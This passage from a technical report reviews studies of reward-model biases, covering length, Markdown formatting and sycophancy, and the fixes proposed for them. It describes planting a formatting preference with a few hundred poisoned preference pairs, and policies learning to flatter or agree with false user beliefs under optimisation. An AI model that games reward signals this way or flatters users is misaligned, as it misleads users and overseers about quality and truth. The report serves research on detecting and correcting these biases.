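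The binned comparison shows that longer outputs scored higher, but not that length raised the scores, because a 230-token answer may also contain more facts than a 100-token one. This is the naive comparison from the previous section, with length as the attribute.

### How much remains after double rewriting

Reber and colleagues used their double-rewrite method to measure the effect of length on the scores of three open reward models, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, ArmoRM and OffsetBias. The texts were film reviews and answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation, because the naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite ones. They plot the effects in units of the scores' spread but don't give the numerical values.

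Their appendix does print ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers, four long and four short, which allow a small calculation:

| Method | Effect of length in the eight answers |
|---|---|
| Naive difference | 0.014 |
| Single rewrite | 0.019 |
| Double rewrite | 0.002 |

The scores ran from about 0.08 to 0.17. Eight answers are far too few for an estimate, but they show how the methods can give different results. When GPT-4o lengthened the four short answers, their scores rose by 0.029 on average. When it shortened them again, the scores fell by only 0.004, so most of the apparent reward for length remained after the added length was removed. One of these answers began without a capital letter, which GPT-4o corrected in both versions.

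NCSOFT built OffsetBias to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length. According to the double-rewrite estimate, OffsetBias reduced the length bias less than the naive estimates suggest, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

Singhal and colleagues tested older reward models trained on other data, so these results do not refute their findings. The results do mean that the share of reward they traced to longer outputs does not measure how much their models rewarded length itself.

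### Whether double rewriting works for length

A rewriter can't change the length of an answer without changing something else. Lengthening an answer adds statements and shortening it removes them, so the side effects probably depend on the direction of the rewrite, which would violate the method's first assumption. Reber and colleagues don't test this for length, so what follows is an inference from their method and samples.

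In the notation of the previous section, the expected estimate becomes

[a(1, Z) − a(0, Z)] + [average b(ξ) after lengthening − average b(ξ) after shortening]

The second bracket is zero only if both directions have the same side effects on the score. Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 points for length alone. If lengthening also adds useful facts worth 0.3, the estimate is 0.5, which is too high. If lengthening adds filler that costs 0.2, the estimate is zero, which hides the preference for length. The small effects they found could therefore mean either that there is no preference for length or that a penalty for filler offsets a real one.

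The printed samples contain hints of the second case. One long answer was about why its writer had left the website Digg. GPT-4o shortened it, then lengthened it again, adding the remark that "it was quite a journey", and the score fell slightly. The four long answers averaged 0.123 as written, 0.114 after shortening and 0.114 after lengthening again. Lengthening didn't raise the average, perhaps because GPT-4o couldn't restore the details it had deleted.

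GPT-4o may also leave much of the added text in the shortened version. The two versions then differ less in length than they should, which shrinks the estimated effect. For example, one short list of the advantages of solid-state drives began with "Smaller form factors available". After GPT-4o lengthened the list and then shortened it, this entry still explained that the drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices.

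The earlier test with a sentiment classifier couldn't expose these errors, because added facts have little effect on whether a review sounds positive. Reporting the word counts of both rewritten versions and the number of facts that appear in only one would be an easy first step. Until then, the result is good evidence that naive comparisons exaggerate length bias, but weaker evidence that little of it remains.

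### Wordy correct answers against wrong ones

Mathematics makes it easier to separate length from correctness, because a solution can become much longer while its answer stays the same. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used this to test five reward models. Three were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. The Llama-based one led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The other two were an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI and a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa.

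Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 100 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The experiment used one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times longer with the same answer, which raised the average to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

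| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa couldn't tell a correct solution from an incorrect one of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects the added words. It would presumably also prefer a verbose wrong solution to a concise correct one, but the experiment had no verbose wrong solutions. The four newer models showed the opposite preference. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

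Part of the penalty may be due to mistakes in the longer solutions. A small model can introduce mistakes when it pads a solution to 477 words, and the description of the experiment mentions a correctness check on the original solutions but none on the rewrites. The experiment also had no second rewrite to cancel the effect of Llama's style. However, the drop of 25 points is large enough that mistakes would have to be common to explain all of it.

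A simple correlation would have given the opposite impression of the newer models. All five models tended to give longer responses in RewardBench 2 higher scores. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.61 for DeBERTa and 0.27 to 0.47 for the others, including 0.37 for the Allen Institute model, which had penalised verbose solutions most. These correlations mix responses to different prompts, whose scores have arbitrary offsets, and the longer responses may be better.

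### What an unbiased reward model should do with length

A response can have more words without giving the reader more information. Repeating a step of a proof adds only length, while adding a missing safety warning adds both length and information. A reward model that did not respond to length would have to treat these two additions alike, unless it could recognise the information separately.

People also want different lengths for different questions. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, where readers tend to want detail, and a question about what makes garlic spicy, where they want a direct answer. If length were required to have no effect, a preference for detail in the first case would count as an error.

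A more defensible standard is that length must not outweigh correctness. Fein and colleagues adopt something close to it. They don't ask for neutrality about length in general, but they do want it to make no difference to the reward when correctness is fixed, so that verbosity can't lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. The last part is the essential one, and it can hold even when length has some effect. Let c be the number of points by which a correct answer beats a wrong one of the same length, and ℓ the points that extra length adds to either. Then

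- a verbose correct answer beats a concise wrong one if c + ℓ > 0
- a concise correct answer beats a verbose wrong one if c − ℓ > 0

If a reward model adds c points for correctness and ℓ points for verbosity, a correct answer outscores a wrong one regardless of their lengths when c is larger than the size of ℓ, whether ℓ is a bonus or a penalty. This holds with c = 2 and ℓ = 0.5. If c drops to 0.3 and ℓ stays at 0.5, a verbose wrong answer beats a concise correct one by 0.2 points.

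This standard is enough for ranking a correct answer against a wrong one, but not for reinforcement learning. A length bonus of 0.5 never outweighs a correctness gap of 2, but with a small β it can still make most correct answers verbose, much as the bonus for praise does in the first section. We then need to know whether readers want the extra length, and GSM8K can't be used to find out because its solutions are only right or wrong.

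### What happens when developers remove the preference

Attempts to fix length bias also test the diagnosis. If a reward model gave higher scores for useless words, removing that preference should produce shorter outputs that are at least as good.

In the preference data that Singhal and colleagues examined, the longer response was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The reward models learned a strong dependence on length from this fairly modest imbalance. Among eight outputs for the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on the three datasets. The models had little confidence on most training pairs. Where they were confident, they usually scored the longer response higher, including when it was the wrong choice.

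They then discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference. This worked well on Stack, where the policy's outputs shrank from 257 tokens to 148 and the simulated judges preferred them to the uncorrected policy's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model still gave longer responses higher scores (the correlation was 0.62), and the judges preferred the new policy's outputs only 44% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned mostly to score longer answers higher.

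For another fix, they paired a response with one written for a different prompt and trained the reward model to prefer the relevant one. On WebGPT, this cut the policy's outputs from 230 tokens to 139, and the judges were almost evenly split between the shorter and longer outputs (49%). So the roughly 90 tokens removed per answer had added nothing these judges valued.

ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the reward model instead of the data. Two scoring layers share one language model. Training pushes one layer's score to correlate with length and the other's not to, and reinforcement learning then uses only the second. Bu and colleagues compared it with length balancing and with their own method, which keeps both scores and adds a third layer that reads the prompt x and sets a weight w(x):

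total reward = quality score + w(x) × length score

They trained all of these on WebGPT, starting from the 7-billion-parameter chat model Vicuna, and had GPT-4o compare each policy with the uncorrected one.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Policy length (tokens) | Policy won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 | – |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 | 25% / 45% |
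| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| Prompt-dependent weight | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 | 37% / 28% |

Removing the preference for length everywhere made the outputs shorter and somewhat worse, while letting it vary with the prompt made them shorter and better. This supports the view that some of the preference was legitimate. However, the accuracy figures are not conclusive, because length may have influenced the people who provided the labels. It may have influenced GPT-4o too.

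In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) train a reward model on counterfactual pairs. When the model prefers a long response A to a shorter response B, they have GPT-4o-mini shorten A to the length of B while keeping its content. If the model then prefers B, they conclude that it had preferred A because of its length, and train it to prefer B to the shortened A. They also train it to prefer A to a version of the same length with worse content. Of 49,861 pairs in which the preferred response was longer, 47% reversed in more than half of such comparisons. As with any test based on reversals, pairs with close scores reverse more easily. A shortened response may also have lost content, and a filter meant to catch this removed less than 1% of the rewrites.

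They then trained policies from a 3-billion-parameter model and compared them with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval, an automatic test. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if both models wrote equally long answers.

| Policy | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| Uncorrected reward model | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
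| ODIN | 1,026 | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Counterfactual training | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

Counterfactual training nearly halved response length and raised even the plain win rate by 4 points. ODIN cut length as much but lost most of its wins, and did far worse than in the other comparison. In both comparisons, researchers reimplemented ODIN to compete with their own method, so neither is an ideal test of it.

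The reward models improved less than the policies' gains would suggest. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter response, the uncorrected model scored that response higher 24.9% of the time and the corrected one 49.3%. The correction removed the preference for length but left accuracy on these pairs at about chance. On the first version of RewardBench, where chance is also 50%, the uncorrected model averaged 48.6% and the corrected one 50.6%. It is therefore unclear whether the policy improved because its reward model judged content better.

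Fein and colleagues corrected their five reward models without retraining them. They averaged each model's internal states for verbose and for concise correct solutions, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the state h of every new response before scoring it:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The Allen Institute model's accuracy on verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with no loss on concise ones. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which confirms that it had relied on length.

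They also tried the correction in best-of-n selection, using 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem from a small Llama model. The share of problems for which DeBERTa picked a correct solution rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. For the four newer models it changed by at most 0.2 points, although the correction had raised three of them by 8 to 19 points on the verbose rewrites. The newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length among ordinary solutions to the same problem. A bias that is obvious on purpose-made rewrites can therefore make little or no difference when selecting among a policy's usual outputs. Reinforcement learning could still move a policy towards lengths where the bias matters, but they didn't train a policy to test this.

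Huang and colleagues published a different correction in 2025 that adjusts scores using the overall relationship between length and reward. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation across all responses from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average size within each prompt rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The five models' average accuracy in picking GSM8K solutions fell from 62.1% to 61.2%.

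## Measuring the effect of formatting

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because a program can delete the asterisks around a bold phrase without changing any words. Chatbots usually format text with Markdown, a notation that uses double asterisks for bold text, number signs for headings, and hyphens or numbers for list items. A reward model receives these symbols as ordinary characters.

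### Deleting the markup or rewriting the text

The simplest edit is to delete formatting symbols with a regular expression (regex), a search pattern that finds them. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied deletion rules to 18,537 responses and left the rest of the text unchanged. The responses came from policies trained against a small reward model, which then scored the edited versions. Deleting headings and bold lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting all three together lowered it by 0.485, 2.4 times the sum of the separate effects.

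The formats can partly substitute for one another. List markers add 0.485 − 0.174 = 0.311 to the reward of a response that has no headings or bold, but only 0.028 to that of a response that does. Someone who tested list markers only in the second kind of response would conclude that they barely affect the reward.

Deleting formatting keeps the words the same, but it can leave a text that nobody would write. A heading becomes a few words alone on a line, and a list without markers is still a series of short lines. If the reward model penalises that layout, the comparison overestimates how much the formatting adds to the score. Some formatting also carries content or tone. Removing a link may remove a source, and changing "Sure!" to "Sure." makes the response less enthusiastic.

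A language model can turn a list into a proper paragraph, but it has to add connecting words and may change other things. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses in Markdown and then remove only the markup. They used regex checks to confirm that the plain versions contained no markup, and read 50 pairs to check that the content matched. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, told rewriting models from three companies to keep the length, tone, facts and all other formatting. They still caution that the edits may bring some other changes with them. It makes sense to try both methods, since broken layout mainly affects the first and new wording affects only the second.

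### Which formats people and models favour

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) began *From Lists to Emojis* by counting formats in existing preference data. The table compares the percentage of responses that contained each format in 49,865 human votes from the website LMSYS Arena and 169,927 GPT-4 judgements from AlpacaEval.

| Format | People: preferred | People: rejected | GPT-4: preferred | GPT-4: rejected |
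|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7.6 | 4.5 | 42.8 | 16.8 |
| Lists | 38.8 | 31.7 | 61.7 | 50.0 |
| Emojis | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 21.8 |
| Links | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure") | 7.3 | 6.5 | 10.1 | 9.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preferences are typically stronger than people's. Their data clearly support this for bold, which was 2.5 times as common in the responses GPT-4 preferred as in those it rejected, compared with 1.7 times for people. For lists the ratio was about 1.2 for both, and for exclamation marks it was slightly higher for people. The comparisons also don't adjust for other differences between responses. The preferred responses were longer in both datasets, and better chatbots may use more formatting.

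They then ran a controlled test in which, for each format, they collected 200 responses that contained it, removed it, and had seven preference models compare the two versions. They don't explain how they removed the formats, so the side effects are hard to judge. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the formatted version, counting a tie as half.

| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative opening |
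|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Pairwise Llama-3-8B | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 21.0 |

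Only the first three are reward models with a separate scoring layer, the type this report covers. With 200 pairs, a figure near 50% could be off by about 7 points. Two of the figures for lists are also doubtful, because the paper's own breakdown of wins and ties gives 82% for Zephyr and 71% for GPT-4 Turbo.

The three scalar reward models all favoured bold and penalised exclamation marks, and FsfairX rejected emojis in 85% of pairs. Whether a reward model favours formatting therefore depends on the format. Correcting a model can also weaken one formatting preference while strengthening another. OffsetBias, the corrected version of FsfairX, had a preference for bold 18 points lower than FsfairX's, but a preference for lists 15.5 points higher.

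### Planting a preference with a few hundred pairs

To find out how little data it takes to create such a preference, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses graded by GPT-4. They first deleted every example that contained bold text or lists, then added pairs of responses that differed only in formatting, always labelling the formatted one as better. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the resulting model preferred the formatted version.

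| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold planted: prefers bold | Lists planted: prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5 |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% of it is at most about 500 pairs. Roughly 100 pairs were enough to raise the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. A model trained with both 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs preferred bold in 83% of tests and lists in 80%.

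The small percentages make the result look more alarming than it is. Zhang and colleagues had deleted the natural examples, so the planted pairs were almost the only evidence about these formats, and they all favored the formatted response. The two responses in each planted pair differed only in format, so the model could reduce its training loss on that pair only by rewarding the format. The same 500 pairs would probably have less effect in a dataset with many formatted responses that lose. But bold appeared in under 4% of responses in two of the four preference datasets they examined, so some real datasets may also contain little evidence against a preference for bold that arose by chance.

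*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses the same planted shares and reports preferences of 89.0% for bold and 92.5% for lists before correction. The same figures appear in *From Lists to Emojis*, so they shouldn't count as an independent replication.

### How the preference reached the policy

Zhang and colleagues used the reward model with both planted preferences to select responses and train policies. In best-of-n selection from an ordinary Llama-3-8B chat model, raising n from 1 to 256 increased the share of selected responses with bold from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest for a reward model that preferred each format in at least 80% of controlled pairs. The responses in each of those pairs differed only in format, so even a tiny bonus for the format could decide which scored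 higher. Among 256 responses that also differ in other qualities, those qualities can outweigh the bonus, and for some prompts every candidate may have had the same format.

Training had a much larger effect. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses by making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here the policy wrote five responses to each prompt, and the pair consisted of the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. One version did this once for 60,000 prompts. The iterative version split the prompts into three rounds and used the latest policy to write the responses in each round. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, also used responses from the policy as it changed. All three started from a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold.

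| Training | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

One round of DPO multiplied the odds of using bold by about 12, and three rounds multiplied them by about 99. The theory of the optimal policy suggests one reason. Each round penalised distance only from the previous round's policy, so if every round reached its optimum, the bonuses would compound:

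probability after k rounds ∝ original probability × exp(k · r(x, y) / β)

A bonus that multiplies the odds of bold by 5 in one round would then multiply them by 125 in three.

The win rates rose as well, but it's unclear how much the answers improved. The length-controlled win rate corrects for length but not formatting, and its judge was a GPT-4 model. Models in that family strongly favour bold text and lists. Accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with three rounds of DPO and fell to 73.6% with PPO.

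Zhang and colleagues didn't run iterative DPO or PPO with a reward model trained without planted pairs, so we can't say how much of the increase came from those pairs. In a separate DPO experiment on the ordinary chat model, even the reward model without planted pairs increased the use of both formats. They also list a policy from an earlier project involving some of the same researchers, which used iterative DPO from the same starting model and a reward model trained on more preference data. That policy used bold in 41.5% of its responses and lists in 48.7%. The earlier project had no planted pairs, so ordinary preference data can evidently produce an even larger increase in bold.

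A reward model's measured preference for a format also doesn't show how far a policy will move. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained eight reward models with raised or lowered rewards for particular formats, used each to train six policies for 200 steps, and fixed their forecasts in advance. They excluded two reward models because length ran out of control. Forecasts based on the change in each format's deletion effect got the direction right in all 20 cases where the forecast was consistent, but explained only 50% of how far formatting and length moved. Forecasts based on how each feature varied with the change in reward across the policy's own samples explained 82%. Most of the difference came from length, which rose or fell with the formats but can't be measured by deleting markup.

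### Why one number per format is not enough

Before using their method to search for unknown biases, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy checked it by measuring seven format preferences in Skywork-V2-8B, the Llama-based Skywork model from the length tests. On 512 varied prompts, the model favoured only bold. On 64 prompts that asked how to do everyday tasks, it also strongly favoured lists. The two sets differed in source as well as topic, since the varied prompts came from existing datasets and a language model wrote the everyday ones. Someone who tested only the varied prompts would have concluded that this reward model doesn't reward lists.

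Suppose lists add 1.0 to the score on how-to prompts, which make up 5% of the total, and subtract 0.05 on all the others. The average effect is

0.05 × 1.0 − 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0025

This average is practically zero, but a policy can learn when to use lists, because the formula for the optimal policy applies to each prompt separately. With β at 0.1, the odds of a list would rise by a factor of about 22,000 on a how-to prompt and fall by about 40% on other prompts. The measured effect of a format therefore needs to be reported with the prompts used, preferably with separate results for different kinds of request. The effect also depends on the formatting already in the response, as the values of 0.311 and 0.028 for list markers show.

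### Removing the preference

When Zhang and colleagues deleted formatted responses from the training data, they lost 57% of the pairs. The reward model became neutral about bold and lists, but its average score over the four parts of RewardBench fell from 84.5% to 78.4%. They got better results by adapting ODIN, which uses two scoring layers to separate length from quality. Bold is so rare that many training batches contain none, which makes its correlation with the score unstable. They therefore grouped the formatted pairs and skipped the correction for batches without any. This reduced the preference for bold to 50.5% and the preference for lists to 53%, with an average RewardBench score of 85.7%.

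Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to suppress five style biases without retraining. They ran 500 RewardBench examples through a reward model and recorded each neuron's activation, a single number in the model's internal computation. They found the neurons whose activations correlated most strongly with each style feature, positively or negatively. When scoring new responses, they fixed each of these neurons at its median activation, so its value was the same for every response. The intervention changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, and 0.085% in FsfairX.

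As a test of the intervention, each reward model picked the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. The table shows how often the best response had more of the feature than the worst, before and after the intervention, leaving out ties.

| Feature | How they counted it | GRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | characters | 54.9% → 51.7% | 63.2% → 63.4% |
| Paragraphs | blank lines | 55.9% → 52.1% | 57.4% → 57.8% |
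| Overlap | share of the response's tokens also in the prompt | 55.5% → 56.0% | 54.6% → 54.2% |
| Exclamation marks | number of marks | 67.6% → 61.9% | 52.0% → 53.0% |
| Bold | number of double asterisks | 65.3% → 65.0% | 67.1% → 68.3% |

The method reduced three of the five in GRM and nothing much in FsfairX, and in neither model did it noticeably reduce the preference for bold. The policies show the same thing. Gemma-2-9b averaged 14.8 double asterisks per response before DPO, 21.2 after training on GRM's choices and 20.1 after training on the corrected GRM's. (Lists were not among the five features.)

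Even so, a Llama policy trained on choices made by the corrected FsfairX won 51.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons, up from 49.7%. Shinoda and colleagues attribute such gains to debiasing, but none of the five measured preferences in FsfairX had fallen by even half a point, so this gain is either noise or has another cause.

Sun, Yu and colleagues had more success with formatting. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They switched off the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown in their matched pairs, which differ only in markup. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better response has the plainer style. The matched pairs may explain the greater success, since a neuron that correlates with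 bold across different responses may be responding to length instead. Both studies found the relevant features mostly in early layers, which suggests that the models detect formatting as a surface pattern.

### When a preference for structure is a bias

Here too, the rate at which people prefer the formatted version is a better standard for reward models than the rate of about 50% that Zhang and colleagues propose for an unbiased model. In the human study described earlier, people mostly shared reward models' preference for structured answers. Numbered steps, for instance, are easier to follow than a paragraph when assembling a shelf.

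In an example from *From Lists to Emojis*, GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about the shadow of a 60-metre building. Both gave the correct length, 148.51 metres. GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous answer, but switched to the other when Zhang and colleagues added bold to it. They treat this as style outweighing substance, but a reader who only wanted the length might reasonably prefer the bolded answer because it is easier to scan.

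Formatting bias is clearer when the formatted answer is wrong. Shinoda and colleagues give an example in which one response, with bold text and a cheerful opening, attributes autumn colours to an invented "autumn hormone", while a plain response explains them correctly. FsfairX scored the false answer at −3.0312 and the correct one at −3.0468, which corresponds to a preference of only 50.4% for the false answer. The responses also differ in length and tone, so bold text may not be the only cause. The main failure is that correctness raised the score too little to outweigh style.

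A reward model can do well on tests built only from such conflicts by having the opposite bias. *BiasReducer* collects human votes in which one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown, but lost. A reward model that always chose the shorter, plainer response would score 100% on them. When Shinoda and colleagues tested another group's length correction on FsfairX, it largely replaced a preference for style with a preference against it. Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 49.8% to 80.1%, but accuracy on the easy part, where the better response is also the more styled one, fell from 88.4% to 59.6%.

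People may also like some formatting without wanting ever more of it. The trained policies that Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined averaged about 16 headings and bold phrases combined, plus another 15 list markers, per response. Removing all of these and asking people which version they prefer would show whether they want any structure at all. Removing half of them and comparing that version with the original, using both the reward model and human judges, would show whether the policy formats too heavily.

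## Measuring the effect of flattery, agreement and expressed confidence

Deleting bold text leaves the message of a response alone. Deleting agreement with the user may change the message itself, because a response that stops agreeing may also become correct, or blunter, or less sure of itself. Researchers often use the word *sycophancy* for several of these properties at once. Three of them need separate tests: praise of the user, agreement with what the user believes, and a confident tone. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. A minimal edit for each property would be:

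| Property | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Praise | "It's Canberra." and "What a thoughtful question! It's Canberra." |
| Confidence | "The answer is Canberra." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra." |
| Agreement | "Sydney" and "Canberra", first for the plain question, then with "I think it's Sydney" added to the question |

Agreement takes four scores instead of two. "Sydney" is wrong, so a single comparison with "Canberra" would mix agreement with correctness. If x is the plain question and x′ is the question with the user's guess,

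effect of agreement = [r(x′, Sydney) − r(x′, Canberra)] − [r(x, Sydney) − r(x, Canberra)]

The prompt constants cancel within each bracket. If "Canberra" leads by 2.0 points without the guess and by 0.5 with it, the effect of agreement is 1.5 points. "Canberra" still scores higher in both cases, so a test that counts only reversals would detect no sycophancy.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a related point about tests of chatbots. A response can be polite, or admit uncertainty, without endorsing a false premise, so evaluators should measure agreement, correctness and calibration separately. (A calibrated model expresses more confidence when it is more likely to be right.)

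### What people's choices reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed agreement from the preference data to the reward model and on to the policy. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted

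P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))]

where φᵢ is 1 if A has more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score built from labelled features. It predicted 71.3% of the human choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive, and truthful responses also did better. Training can magnify a preference this small, as with the bonus for praise in the first section. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the favoured behaviour by about 11.

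The regression doesn't show whether agreement with the user was warranted, but Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined this in three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. A language model rated how far each response agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation, and labelled the user's claim with a category such as valid, invalid or contested. On 299 test items, the model matched the majority label of three of the researchers 92% of the time. Each gap in the last two columns is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

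| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the common view that human feedback simply teaches models to flatter. Their conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader had marked invalid. Those voters were real users judging answers to their own questions,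 whereas crowdworkers were paid to play the user in HH-RLHF.

The comparisons use existing responses and don't adjust for their other qualities, so, as with any naive difference, those qualities may explain part of the result. A dataset full of valid claims also doesn't guarantee a good reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such a dataset can correctly reward agreement with those claims and still teach a model that agreement in general earns a higher score.

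### How one reward model could both lower and raise sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared three kinds of reply to a user who states one: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agrees with the user. The reward model scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

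The 95% figure is weaker evidence about the effect of agreement than it seems. The agreeing replies were the ones a related reward model scored highest among 4,096 samples, so they were already selected for high scores, and they contained arguments that the bare corrections lacked. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up showed a similar pattern, choosing the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

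Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n with up to 32 samples made the policy less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy repeated the mistaken attribution more often, and its tendency to praise an argument more when the user liked it grew stronger. The policies were already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed.

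A fall in sycophancy doesn't show that the reward model was neutral about it. Sharma and colleagues made a second version of the reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation, and selecting with this version consistently produced less sycophantic responses than selecting with the original. They also drew 4,096 samples per misconception from a policy told to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the original reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A perfect selector would have done so only about 25% of the time, because the samples included a truthful reply in the other cases.

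Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation raises agreement with a false belief. In the notation used here, let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the original policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its corrections. For the optimal policy,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × m₁ / m₀

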